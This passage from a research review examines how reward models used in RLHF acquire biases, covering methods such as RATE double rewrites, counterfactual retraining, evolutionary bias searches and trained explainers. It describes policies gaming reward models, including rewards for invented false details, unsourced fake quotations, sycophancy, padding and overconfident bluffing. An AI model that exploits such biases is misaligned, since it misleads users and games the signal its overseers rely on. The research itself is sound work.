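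They tested the method on 150 comparisons each from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, its harmlessness dataset, and HelpSteer2, which has much longer responses. The three reward models were small: two DeBERTa models with 0.4 billion parameters each and a Pythia model with 1.4 billion. The table shows how often at least one edit reversed the preference. In the random method, GPT-4o made 15 changes to each response without targeting any attribute.

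| Response edited | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 15 attributes | 81% | 76% | 83% |
| Winner | Random | 84% | 64% | 86% |
| Loser | 15 attributes | 98% | 85% | 39% |
| Loser | Random | 23% | 38% | 5% |
| Each of the two | 15 attributes | 80% | 69% | 33% |
| Each of the two | Random | 21% | 22% | 4% |

Most of the advantage comes from editing the losing response, because random changes rarely improve a response and the random method had no instruction to improve it. In an ablation that removed the instruction to centre changes on particular words, the figures in the second-to-last row hardly moved (80%, 64% and 39%). But on the helpfulness data, the share of comparisons in which both responses also had a semifactual fell from 74% to 13%. So the instruction to make a response better or worse produces the reversals, and the word lists keep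 the edits small enough that some of them don't reverse the comparison. Seeing which changes matter requires both edits that reverse it and edits that don't.

Each edit may change more than the attribute it's named after, because the second prompt also tells GPT-4o to make the response better or worse than its rival overall. In an example about betting on dog fights, the losing response was edited separately for appropriateness, correctness, harmlessness, neutrality and relevance. The edited versions were all arguments against the betting, so the five edits made much the same change, and all of them raised the reward. A reversal shows that an edit was enough to change the preference, but one has to read the edit to find out what it changed.

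Reading the edits can also reveal unexpected faults. Many of the harmless responses ask the user something like "What do you mean?", and GPT-4o often made them less appropriate by inserting "the hell". Jiang and colleagues collected 110 pairs of original and edited responses of this kind and scored them with five reward models. The Pythia model preferred the rude version in 75% of pairs, and the two DeBERTa models did in 51% and 56%. Two stronger models with 8 billion parameters preferred it in 30% and 15%.

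### From single preferences to general sensitivity

To describe a reward model's behaviour more generally, Jiang and colleagues drew 500 comparisons from each dataset and kept those where all three reward models preferred the same response. For each attribute, they then calculated the preference flip rate, which is the share of comparisons where editing that attribute reversed the preference. They calculated separate rates for edits to the preferred response and edits to the rejected one, because different attributes often reverse the preference in each case.

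One result works as a check on the method. Of the three reward models, only the newer DeBERTa had trained on the harmlessness data. On those data, it was most sensitive to edits to the winning response that concerned harmlessness, private information, neutrality and avoiding the question. Its ranking of the attributes correlated only weakly with those of the other two models (rank correlations of 0.16 and 0.10), which were more similar to each other (0.68).

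A flip rate depends on the winner's lead in reward as well as on the attribute. Suppose hedging lowers the reward of every response by 1. Adding hedging to the winners then reverses every preference if they lead by 0.5 and none if they lead by 2, although the effect on the reward is the same. On HelpSteer2, edits of the loser reversed the Pythia model's preferences much more often than the DeBERTa models' preferences, whatever the attribute. The Pythia model may be unusually sensitive to edits in general, or its winners may just have had smaller leads.

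Flip rates also put two very different results in the same category. In the dog-fight example, making the winning response disrespectful to the user raised its reward in the newer DeBERTa model. Because the response still won, this counts as a semifactual, just like an edit with no effect. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest finer categories. Measuring the size of each change in reward, as an average treatment effect does, would also solve it.

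### Rewriting once and rewriting twice

Measuring an average treatment effect requires each response both with and without the attribute, but usually only one version exists. The naive estimate compares the average rewards of responses that have the attribute and responses that lack it, without adjusting for other differences between them. Reber and colleagues instead had GPT-4o write the missing version, with instructions such as to make an answer longer but "change *nothing* else".

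GPT-4o does change other things, such as correcting spelling when nobody asks it to. To see how much this matters, Reber and colleagues took film reviews from IMDB and chose an attribute that should not affect the reward, namely whether a review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and then rewrote the result to start with a vowel again.

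| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, but this difference reflects the reward model's penalty for typos, not a strong penalty for opening vowels. Comparing the second rewrite with the first gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because GPT-4o has corrected the spelling in both.

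This second comparison is RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. For each response, RATE takes the reward of the rewrite with the attribute and subtracts the reward of the rewrite without it. The rewrite with the attribute is the second one if the original response had the attribute, and the first one if it didn't. The estimate is the average of these differences. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

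The effect can also be averaged separately for responses that have the attribute and responses that lack it, and the two averages may differ. For example, making helpful answers unhelpful might lower the reward more than making unhelpful answers helpful would raise it. The average for responses that lack the attribute shows how much reward a policy could gain by adding it.

### When the errors cancel

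Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, RATE is correct on average and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses.

The first is that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction. If GPT-4o corrects typos both when it adds an attribute and when it removes it, the corrections cancel. But if it shortens responses when it removes jargon and doesn't lengthen them when it adds jargon, part of the measured effect of jargon will be an effect of length. Some evidence suggests that direction does matter. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model rated the quality of direct rewrites 9.4 out of 10 when they added an attribute and 8.0 when they removed one. This doesn't prove that RATE's estimates are biased, but removing an attribute is evidently harder for rewriters than adding one.

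The proof also assumes that the second rewrite has the same side effects as the first, which rules out errors that build up. Suppose each rewrite polishes the text, adding 0.2 to the reward. The extra polish then raises the second rewrite's reward by 0.2 relative to the first, so the estimate is 0.2 too high for responses that started with the attribute and 0.2 too low for the rest. With equal numbers of each, the errors cancel, but if 80% of the responses started with the attribute, the estimate is 0.12 too high.

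The second assumption is additivity. The reward has to be a sum of two parts, one that depends on the attribute and on whatever the rewriter leaves alone, and one that depends on whatever the rewriter changes by accident. The following rewards break this assumption:

| | Untidy text | Tidy text |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answer | 0 | 1 |
| Confident answer | 0 | 3 |

Confidence adds 2 points to the reward for tidy text and nothing to the reward for untidy text. Suppose all the original responses are untidy forum posts, and the rewriter always tidies them, whether it is adding or removing confidence. The first assumption then holds perfectly. The true effect of confidence on these posts is 0, but RATE estimates it as 3 − 1 = 2 because both rewrites are tidy.

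The estimate of 2 is correct for the effect of confidence on reward in text that a language model has cleaned up. For someone about to train a policy, this may be more useful than the effect in the original data, because policies write more like GPT-4o than like people on forums. But reporting it as the effect in the original data would be a mistake, and collecting more data would not correct it.

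For simple attributes, responses can be edited without a language model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses fixed rules that each delete one thing, such as a closing summary or a disclaimer, and keep the rest of the text word for word. In 10,907 responses where a rule deleted a summary, it never deleted the line with the answer. But only 87% of the sentences that another rule deleted as disclaimers were disclaimers. Simple deletion rules also cannot turn an unhelpful answer into a helpful one.

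Some attributes don't suit rewriting. One response in Anthropic's data asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes so that they were always the same size. The question has no particular sentiment, so when GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive and then negative again, the result described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues check their rewrites by eye for such cases and avoid datasets where they are common.

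### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues ran three tests in which they gradually strengthened a misleading correlation in the data. An attribute's true effect shouldn't change as the correlation gets stronger, so a good estimate shouldn't either.

The first test used the reviews with typos. As the share of misspelled words grew, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero. The second test replaced the reward model with a classifier that detects positive sentiment and estimated the effect of length, which should hardly affect the classifier's score. The researchers used about 9,000 film reviews to build datasets in which between 50% and 100% of the positive reviews were long and the same share of the negative ones were short. The naive estimate rose sharply as the correlation between length and sentiment increased.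 The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate didn't change.

In both of these tests the right answer was zero or close to it, so a method that always returned zero would have passed. The third test partly answers this objection. It measured the effect of helpfulness on the rewards from ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, as the correlation between helpfulness and complexity increased. RATE's estimate was positive and stayed roughly constant, while the naive estimate grew. This shows that RATE can detect an effect and that the correlation doesn't distort its estimate much. But nobody knows how large the true effect was, so the test can't show that RATE got the size right.

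### How much of length bias is real

When Reber and colleagues compared several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. They suggest that reward models' reputed bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

Eight of the published examples are answers from ELI5, a dataset of explanations written by Reddit users, with rewards from ArmoRM. The first is a short answer about shooter games with careless capitalisation and a reward of 0.1167. GPT-4o made it longer and tidier, and the reward rose to 0.1546. GPT-4o then shortened it but left it tidy, and the reward fell only to 0.1474, so about 0.007 of the original 0.038 gain disappeared with the extra length. Across all eight answers, the average effect of length is 0.014 by the naive method, 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are far too few for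 a reliable estimate, but they show how a single rewrite that changes more than length can make a reward model look biased towards longer answers.

If GPT-4o lengthens an answer while changing nothing else, it has to add words without adding much information. Long answers in ordinary data are often long because they contain more information. RATE therefore comes closer to measuring how much a reward model rewards padding, which is what people usually object to. That effect can be small even when length and reward are strongly correlated.

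Fein and colleagues found that the two can even point in opposite directions. They used school maths problems, for which an answer can be made longer and stay correct. Each problem had a short correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a long version of the correct answer. The short correct answers averaged 171 words and the long ones 477. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long.

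An older DeBERTa model showed the familiar bias towards length: it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was long, but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer reward models were more likely to prefer an incorrect answer when the correct one was long. One of these was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led a major leaderboard for reward models at the time. Yet across the leaderboard's varied prompts, its rewards had a correlation of 0.27 with length. Someone who looked only at that correlation would try to reduce the model's preference for length, which would make things worse on the maps of the maths problems.

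The developers of these newer models chose their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected. That seems likely, but a language model wrote the long versions in a single rewrite, so some of the penalty could be for changes other than length.

### Retraining against a list of biases

An obvious way to stop a reward model from favouring unwanted attributes is to train it on examples in which the response with the attribute is rejected. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried this with five attributes: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In one example, about the benefits of exercise, the response with jargon mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis" where the plain one mentions healthy blood pressure.

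To measure the biases, they first took 100 questions for each attribute and used RATE's double rewrite to make pairs of answers that differed mainly in that attribute. Three people judged each pair. The researchers then calculated two figures for each of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data. Skew is how often a reward model gives a higher score to the version with more of the attribute. Miscalibration is how often its ranking of a pair differs from that of the majority of the judges.

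The reward models preferred the longer version in 60% of pairs, while people preferred it in 34%. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. The reward models most strongly preferred structured answers, choosing them in 90% of pairs, but people chose them about as often. A strong preference for an attribute therefore does not necessarily mean that a reward model has a bias that needs correcting. Miscalibration averaged 39% across the five attributes.

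Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the biases to imbalances in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response had a list-like structure, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models' bias toward long answers must have some other source, because length had about the same relationship with people's choices in this sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter answer.

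The fix, called counterfactual data augmentation, starts from training pairs in which neither response has the unwanted attribute. GPT-4o adds the attribute to the rejected response only. Fine-tuning used 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs, plus some ordinary conversations when the attribute was structure or jargon. It gave the following changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

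| Attribute | New pairs | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | 750 | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

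Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. But the improvement came from two of the five attributes, vagueness and jargon. For the other three, miscalibration rose by an average of 1.7 points, which is well within the margin of error.

After the fine-tuning, the reward models chose the longer answer less often, but their choices matched people's hardly any better than before. They seem to have learned to reward length less without learning when a longer answer is better. The reward model that Min and colleagues retrained on relabelled pairs had the same problem. There may also have been little pattern to learn in people's judgments, since the published agreement rate implies that the three judges were unanimous on only about one in six of the length pairs that had a majority.

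The three judges for vagueness, the attribute that improved most, were researchers on the project. This was reasonable because the questions were about language processing research and required expertise, but it means the best result measures agreement with the people who designed the fix.

Results for structure and sycophancy got slightly worse because the method can only lower the reward for an attribute. In the new pairs, the attribute appears only in rejected responses, so the reward model learns to penalize it everywhere. That helps if the reward model favors the attribute more than people do. But the reward models already agreed with people on structure, and they had chosen the flattering response less often than people had. The measurements from before the fine-tuning could have shown that neither attribute should be corrected this way.

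The new pairs also train the reward model only indirectly not to favor jargon. Suppose the preferred response has a reward of 2, the rejected one has a reward of 0, and jargon adds 1. After GPT-4o adds jargon to the rejected response, the preferred one still leads by 1. The reward model predicts the label with a probability of 0.73, so the pair has a training weight of only 0.27. Pairing the rejected response with its own jargon-filled version, and labeling the plain one as better, would be more direct. The margin would be −1 and the weight 0.73, and the two responses would differ in little besides the jargon.

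The new training pairs also have a problem that RATE was meant to avoid. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrite responses twice to measure the biases but only once to make the training data, so in every new pair GPT-4o has rewritten the rejected response but not the preferred one. A reward model could fit these pairs by penalising anything that reads like a GPT-4o rewrite. Their tests wouldn't reveal this, because GPT-4o rewrote both responses in each test pair. Rewriting the preferred responses too, without adding the attribute, would remove this shortcut.

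Other fixes for listed biases don't depend on rewritten training pairs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) deals with formatting features that a program can count, including characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits the reward model's last layer and uses further fine-tuning on rewritten pairs as a baseline.

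### Correcting one attribute can change others

NCSOFT built its reward model OffsetBias to correct several suspected biases in an earlier one called FsfairX, including a preference for length. When Reber and colleagues compared the two, the effect of length had fallen considerably by the naive estimate but less by RATE's, partly because RATE's estimate for FsfairX was smaller to begin with. RATE's estimates also suggested that OffsetBias might now be penalising complexity, which a developer who checked only length would have missed. Long answers tend to be more complex, so training a reward model to penalise one can easily lead it to penalise the other.

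RATE measures the reward model alone, and Reber and colleagues say it isn't clear how its results carry over to a policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained policies to test the effects of correcting for length. They started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and subtracted a per-token length penalty from the reward. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty reduced the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open answers, fell from 56% to 41%. The policy also stated slightly more confidence in its answers (0.84, up from 0.80), and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

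Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy could no longer earn reward through length and earned it through confidence instead. This is plausible, because a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models tend to score answers higher when they don't hedge. But accuracy fell much more than confidence rose. Shorter answers may leave less room to work out a fact, in which case accuracy would have fallen even with a reward model whose scores didn't depend on confidence. Training without the penalty changed neither measure, so the penalty caused both changes, whatever the mechanism.

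Attributes that seem unrelated can also be correlated in models' responses. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 model responses to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A penalty on length could therefore favour sycophancy, although they found no significant change in sycophancy in their training runs.

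They also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning. Seventeen had results on how a policy behaved after the correction, and five of those showed worse performance in at least one setting. None of the 30 had enough results on the policy's other attributes to rule out that the correction had replaced one bias with another.

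## Finding biases that no one listed in advance

A developer who penalises length will notice that answers have become more confident only if she also measures confidence. Any test that starts from a list of attributes will miss biases that nobody listed. Jiang and colleagues found that a reward model favoured rude questions, but they would have missed this if GPT-4o had not happened to insert "the hell" or if they had not read its edits. Fein and colleagues found that good reward models also favour the styles of particular language models and are influenced by the order of answers, and neither bias is an obvious one to check for.

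Testing a preset list of attributes can also miss a bias even when the right attribute is on the list. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, tested seven kinds of formatting on the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Across 512 varied prompts, bold text was the only kind it favoured. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists, a preference hidden by the average over the varied prompts.

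Broad attributes such as length cause a similar problem. A response can get longer by repeating a point, restating the question or adding related topics, and a reward model may favour only one of these. *BiasReducer* partly addresses this by choosing which attributes to correct for each new dataset, but only from those that someone has already defined.

### Telling a bias from a good preference

A search without a list needs a rule for recognising a bias, since many of the things that raise a reward, such as answering the question, ought to raise it. Wang and colleagues use two models for this. They take pairs of responses that differ mainly in one attribute, A, and calculate two numbers:

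R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the response with A, counting ties as half

The attribute is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that adding it raises the reward on average, but the judge prefers the version with it less than half the time. Suppose that adding "Hope this helps!" to three answers changes their rewards by 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1, and the judge prefers the version with the phrase in one of the three cases. Then R is 0.2 and J is 0.33, so the phrase would count as a bias, although a real test would need more than three answers.

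The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model used in place of people because human judgments would cost too much. Wang and colleagues expect any capable and well-aligned judge to work, and they publish randomly chosen pairs so that readers can check its verdicts. But the definition misses any fault that the judge shares with the reward model. A judge that couldn't supply the number of electors might also rate the confident answer about elections above the honest refusal, and the search would then treat the preference for confidence as legitimate and discard it.

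The definition also sets no minimum effect size, so a tiny effect on the reward counts as a bias if there are enough pairs to distinguish it from zero.

### An evolutionary search

Wang and colleagues search for such attributes with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly tests a population of candidates, keeps the best and makes variations of them. It needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights or training data. It works as follows:

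1. **Prompts.** The researchers wrote 20 topics by hand, including Python debugging, conspiracy theories and events that never happened. Language models turned each topic into scenarios and then into user prompts.
2. **First candidates.** Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt along with their scores, and lists features that separate high scores from low ones. After merging similar suggestions, the search has 64 candidates.
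3. **Testing.** For each candidate, GPT-5 mini edits some of the answers to add the attribute and changes as little else as possible. The search drops up to 40% of the candidates, those with the lowest effect on the reward. The judge then compares the edited and original answers for the rest, and the search drops up to 30% of these, the ones the judge likes most.
4. **Selection.** The search keeps the 16 candidates closest to the Pareto frontier, which consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
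5. **Mutation.** A language model writes four variations of each survivor. The variations and the survivors go back to step 3.

After five rounds, the search has tested 320 attributes for the topic and keeps ten.

In step 2, the language model is given inverted scores, so the answers with the highest rewards appear to be the worst. This primes it to look for faults in them. The instructions also don't mention reward models, because Wang and colleagues didn't want the language model to repeat biases described in its training data.

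They then test the ten finalists on new prompts, with three rewriters from different companies, and correct for the number of candidates. At most about five per topic pass. Finally, they remove duplicates by hand, along with any attributes that people wouldn't mind.

### What the search found

For the Skywork reward model, this left 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues retested them on a final set of unseen prompts, using a stricter threshold and requiring the result to hold for at least two of the three rewriters. Ten of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge.

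The 17 candidate biases vary a lot in importance. One is ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!". Another is responding to a request for help with something unethical by explaining which mistakes usually get people caught. Some are faults only in some contexts. Suggesting a mental health professional to someone in distress is often good advice, but one of the edited answers suggests it to a user who only asked for confirmation that aircraft trails are a plot.

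Wang and colleagues were most surprised by triple spaces between words, which came up in questions about the assistant's political opinions. The idea developed over several rounds:

| Round | Attribute | Effect on reward | Judge's preference for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
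| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

It began with a typo in one of the sampled answers. The first two attributes lowered the reward, so a search for higher rewards alone would have dropped them. The search presumably kept them because the judge rated them so low, and a variation of the second raised the reward.

These figures come from a single rewriter and at most 32 prompts per round, and selecting the strongest results from small samples tends to overestimate them. But Wang and colleagues also tested triple spaces on 240 samples for each topic. The reward model favoured triple spaces more often than not when the user wanted conversational text, though not everywhere.

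The other case examined closely is more worrying. For questions about made-up events, the search's proposed edit was to add a brief, unsourced quotation from a named official. For example, a user asks whether a patch to the game Elden Ring secretly allowed PlayStation 5 and PC players to play together. In the original answer, the assistant admits that it can't verify this, while the edited version adds a made-up statement by the game's developer.

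Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was one case of a broader bias, so they wrote a new attribute by hand, the inclusion of specific invented details that are subtly false. The rewriters had to keep the length and tone roughly the same and leave refusals as refusals. The invented details raised the reward by 2.52 on average (± 0.51), but the judge preferred the responses containing them in only 16% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 2.52 means the reward model predicts a 93% chance that a person would choose the response with the invented details. For triple spaces, the predicted chance is 60%.

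The two biases would also affect a policy differently. With β at 0.5, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of a response with triple spaces by about 2.3, compared with the same response without them. Language models rarely write triple spaces, so the policy would still rarely do so. For invented details the multiplier is about 150, and language models already invent details. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found. They also suggest that rewards for invented details may be one reason RLHF can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate.

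### How far to trust the search

To save money, Wang and colleagues compare each edited answer with the untouched original, which usually lacks the attribute. This is the kind of single rewrite that Reber and colleagues warn about. The two-sided definition gives some protection. If a rewriter tidied up the text while adding an attribute, the reward might rise for that reason. But the judge would probably also like the result better, so the attribute would fail the second condition. In the published examples for triple spaces, the original and edited answers are otherwise word for word the same.

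It is harder to say what the search misses. Wang and colleagues tested its first step by planting biases towards three attributes: opening with a word like "Sure" or "Certainly", using section headings, and using lists. They used the same model as both the reward model and the judge, adding a bonus to its score for the attribute in the first role and subtracting the same amount in the second. They also added random noise to both scores, and checked whether the language model proposed the planted attribute.

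The language model often named the habit that earned a bonus, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus, which implies that its proposals didn't depend much on the scores. Headings, lists and "Certainly" are habits that a language model might name after reading almost any set of chatbot answers. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether it can find strange biases.

The proposals were most reliable when a moderate share of the sampled answers had the attribute, although there were only ten trials per condition. An attribute that none of the answers has is very unlikely to be proposed at this stage. Triple spaces, for example, appeared in none of the original answers and were found only through mutation. When each search tested 320 candidates in total, five rounds of testing did better than three, and three did better than testing all the candidates at once. Wang and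 colleagues ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence.

They conclude that the search probably did not miss any obvious and pervasive bias, but that it did not find every bias. They studied only one family of reward models, mainly because of the cost of the judge.

### Training a model to explain rewards

This kind of search tests hundreds of candidates per topic and has to start again for every new reward model. *RewardExplainer*, a preprint by Jingyi He and colleagues from September 2026, instead trains a language model to write explanations directly. The explainer reads a prompt and two responses, then lists behaviours, which the paper calls mechanisms, that might explain why one response received a higher reward.

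The developers first had GPT-4o write mechanisms for 4,825 pairs of responses, and fine-tuned open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to imitate it. This taught the explainer only what a plausible explanation looks like. To teach it which explanations are right, they had it propose mechanisms for another 4,000 pairs and tested each one. GPT-5.4 mini added the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. A mechanism passed if adding the behaviour raised the reward and removing it lowered the reward.

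One prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" The proposed mechanism is that the better response answers the question directly before giving any context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse response raised its reward from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the direct answer to the end of the better response lowered its reward from 7.1 to 5.8. The mechanism passes, but the two edits don't test quite the same thing. The worse response had muddled the facts by mentioning cattle that "have wings or the ability to fly", so the added sentence also made it more accurate. The second edit, which mostly changed the order, had about half the effect.

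After the tests, the developers train the explainer with DPO. For each pair of responses, the preferred output is the set of mechanisms that passed, and the rejected output is an equal number that didn't.

They evaluated it on 300 new pairs, with three mechanisms for each. The table shows how often a mechanism passed in both directions with the 4-billion-parameter explainer. The contrastive explanations are a version of Jiang and colleagues' method in which GPT-4o picks three attributes from their list of 15.

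| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Learning from the test results clearly helped, and a small model overtook GPT-4o, the much larger model it had started by imitating. But for every reward model, more than half of the mechanisms still fail, even with the larger explainers. A quarter would pass by chance if each edit moved the reward up or down at random.

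The explainer had also trained on essentially the same test, though with a different rewriter. In the developers' second measure, a language model reads a mechanism and guesses which response got the higher reward. For FsfairX, the accuracy of these guesses rose from 74% to 92% with DPO. But a mechanism can help the model guess correctly just by describing a distinctive feature of the winning response, even if that feature didn't affect the reward.

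The explanations can still expose odd behaviour. In one example, two responses gave wrong answers to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, where v is −1. The first gave a step-by-step solution ending in v = 24, and the second only stated v = 4. RM-Mistral-7B gave the first a reward of 4.8 and the second 2.4. Removing the steps from the first response lowered its reward by 3.6, and adding steps to the second raised its reward by 1.3.

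### From explanations to debiasing data

To find biases, the developers gave the explainer 50 preference pairs for each reward model. They kept a mechanism if it passed both edits and the reward model had disagreed with people about which response was better. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered what was left. For RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six biases:

- padding the answer with repetition
- polished, prestigious language
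- restating the user's own context
- broadening the answer to neighbouring topics
- sounding decisive
- adding precise estimates of uncertainty

This rule is looser than the two-sided definition, because people judged whole responses, not the mechanism itself. Suppose a friendly but inaccurate response gets a higher reward than a curt, accurate one, and people prefer the accurate one. If friendliness passes both edits, it becomes a candidate bias, even though people may have objected only to the inaccuracy. GPT-5.5 has to catch such cases.

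The search was only partly free of predefined bias categories, although its developers describe it as free of them. The instructions for generating explanations give examples of possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, redundancy, "prestige language" and confidence, and at least three of the six biases closely match these. About a fifth of the explainer's training pairs also came from datasets about reward hacking, one of which Bharadwaj and colleagues built around their five attributes.

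The fix resembles the one used by Bharadwaj and colleagues. The developers drew 500 ordinary preference pairs for each bias and had GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected response. In a second call, GPT-4o checked that the preferred response was still better and that only the rejected one showed the bias. This left 811 pairs for FsfairX, 775 for RM-Mistral-7B and 528 for the Skywork model. The developers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and fine-tuned each reward model on the mixture.

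The most useful control was another copy of each reward model, fine-tuned on the same total amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows how many points each score changed from the original reward model's. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general ability to judge responses.

| Reward model | Fine-tuning data | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
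|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Targeted and ordinary | +7.6 | +7.8 | +1.7 |
| FsfairX | Ordinary only | +4.6 | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Targeted and ordinary | +8.5 | +5.5 | −1.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Ordinary only | +6.0 | +1.1 | −1.9 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | Targeted and ordinary | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | Ordinary only | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. The targeted pairs made a bigger difference on JudgeBiasBench, at least for the two older reward models. The Skywork model started with higher scores and hardly changed on either benchmark. The results have no error bars, so the Skywork model's differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

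Most of the biases found in RM-Mistral-7B concern wording and presentation. But on RewardHackBench, training this model on the targeted data led to slightly lower scores than training it on ordinary data for style (75.1 against 75.7) and surface features (83.3 against 86.4). The targeted data led to higher scores for broken reasoning, off-topic answers and sycophancy. Perhaps learning to reject well-presented but inferior responses made the reward model give more weight to substance in general. That would be a benefit, but it would not correct the specific biases that the explainer had identified.

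The training data also have the same weakness as those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, because GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response in every targeted pair but never the preferred one. The developers report no experiment, in the paper or its appendices, that trained a policy on a debiased reward model. The scores therefore show that these models choose better between existing responses, but they don't show whether a policy trained on their rewards would write better ones.

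### Finding preferences in the data itself

Researchers can look for unwanted preferences in the comparisons before training a reward model on them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a language model propose principles that explain people's choices, such as a preference for creative answers. Movva et al. use a three-step method that starts from measured differences between responses.

The first step converts each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input using a few active features out of many, then learns 32 features from these differences, with about four active for a typical pair. This step doesn't use people's choices, so the features describe only how the responses differ.

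In the second step, for each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes how the two responses differ. Another language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva et al. keep the description only if its judgments correlate with the feature.

The third step uses logistic regression to estimate how each feature relates to people's choices, holding the difference in length fixed. Each estimate is expressed as a change in win rate, so an effect of +10 points means that responses with more of the feature win 10 points more often than responses with less.

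The features from the first two steps are useful before anyone labels the data because they show how the responses differ, and a dataset can't reveal a preference about something that never varies. In two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, people followed the same instruction to have conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from one language model, which had to write four responses with diverse values, and they differ more in content.

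Movva et al. studied seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the preferences they found.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Gives direct advice instead of asking questions | +7 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
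| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

People comparing Anthropic's responses tended to reject the uncertain ones. A reward model could learn from this to penalise any admission of ignorance, which may help explain why Bai and colleagues' reward models preferred the confident answer about elections to an honest refusal. But the labelers didn't necessarily like bluffing, because an uncertain response may often have been a poor answer to a question that the other response answered well.

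A reward model trained on the Community Alignment data could overgeneralise in the same way about sustainability, penalising the subject even when a user asks about it. Most of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the 34 points. Movva et al. read the examples and found that the responses brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant.

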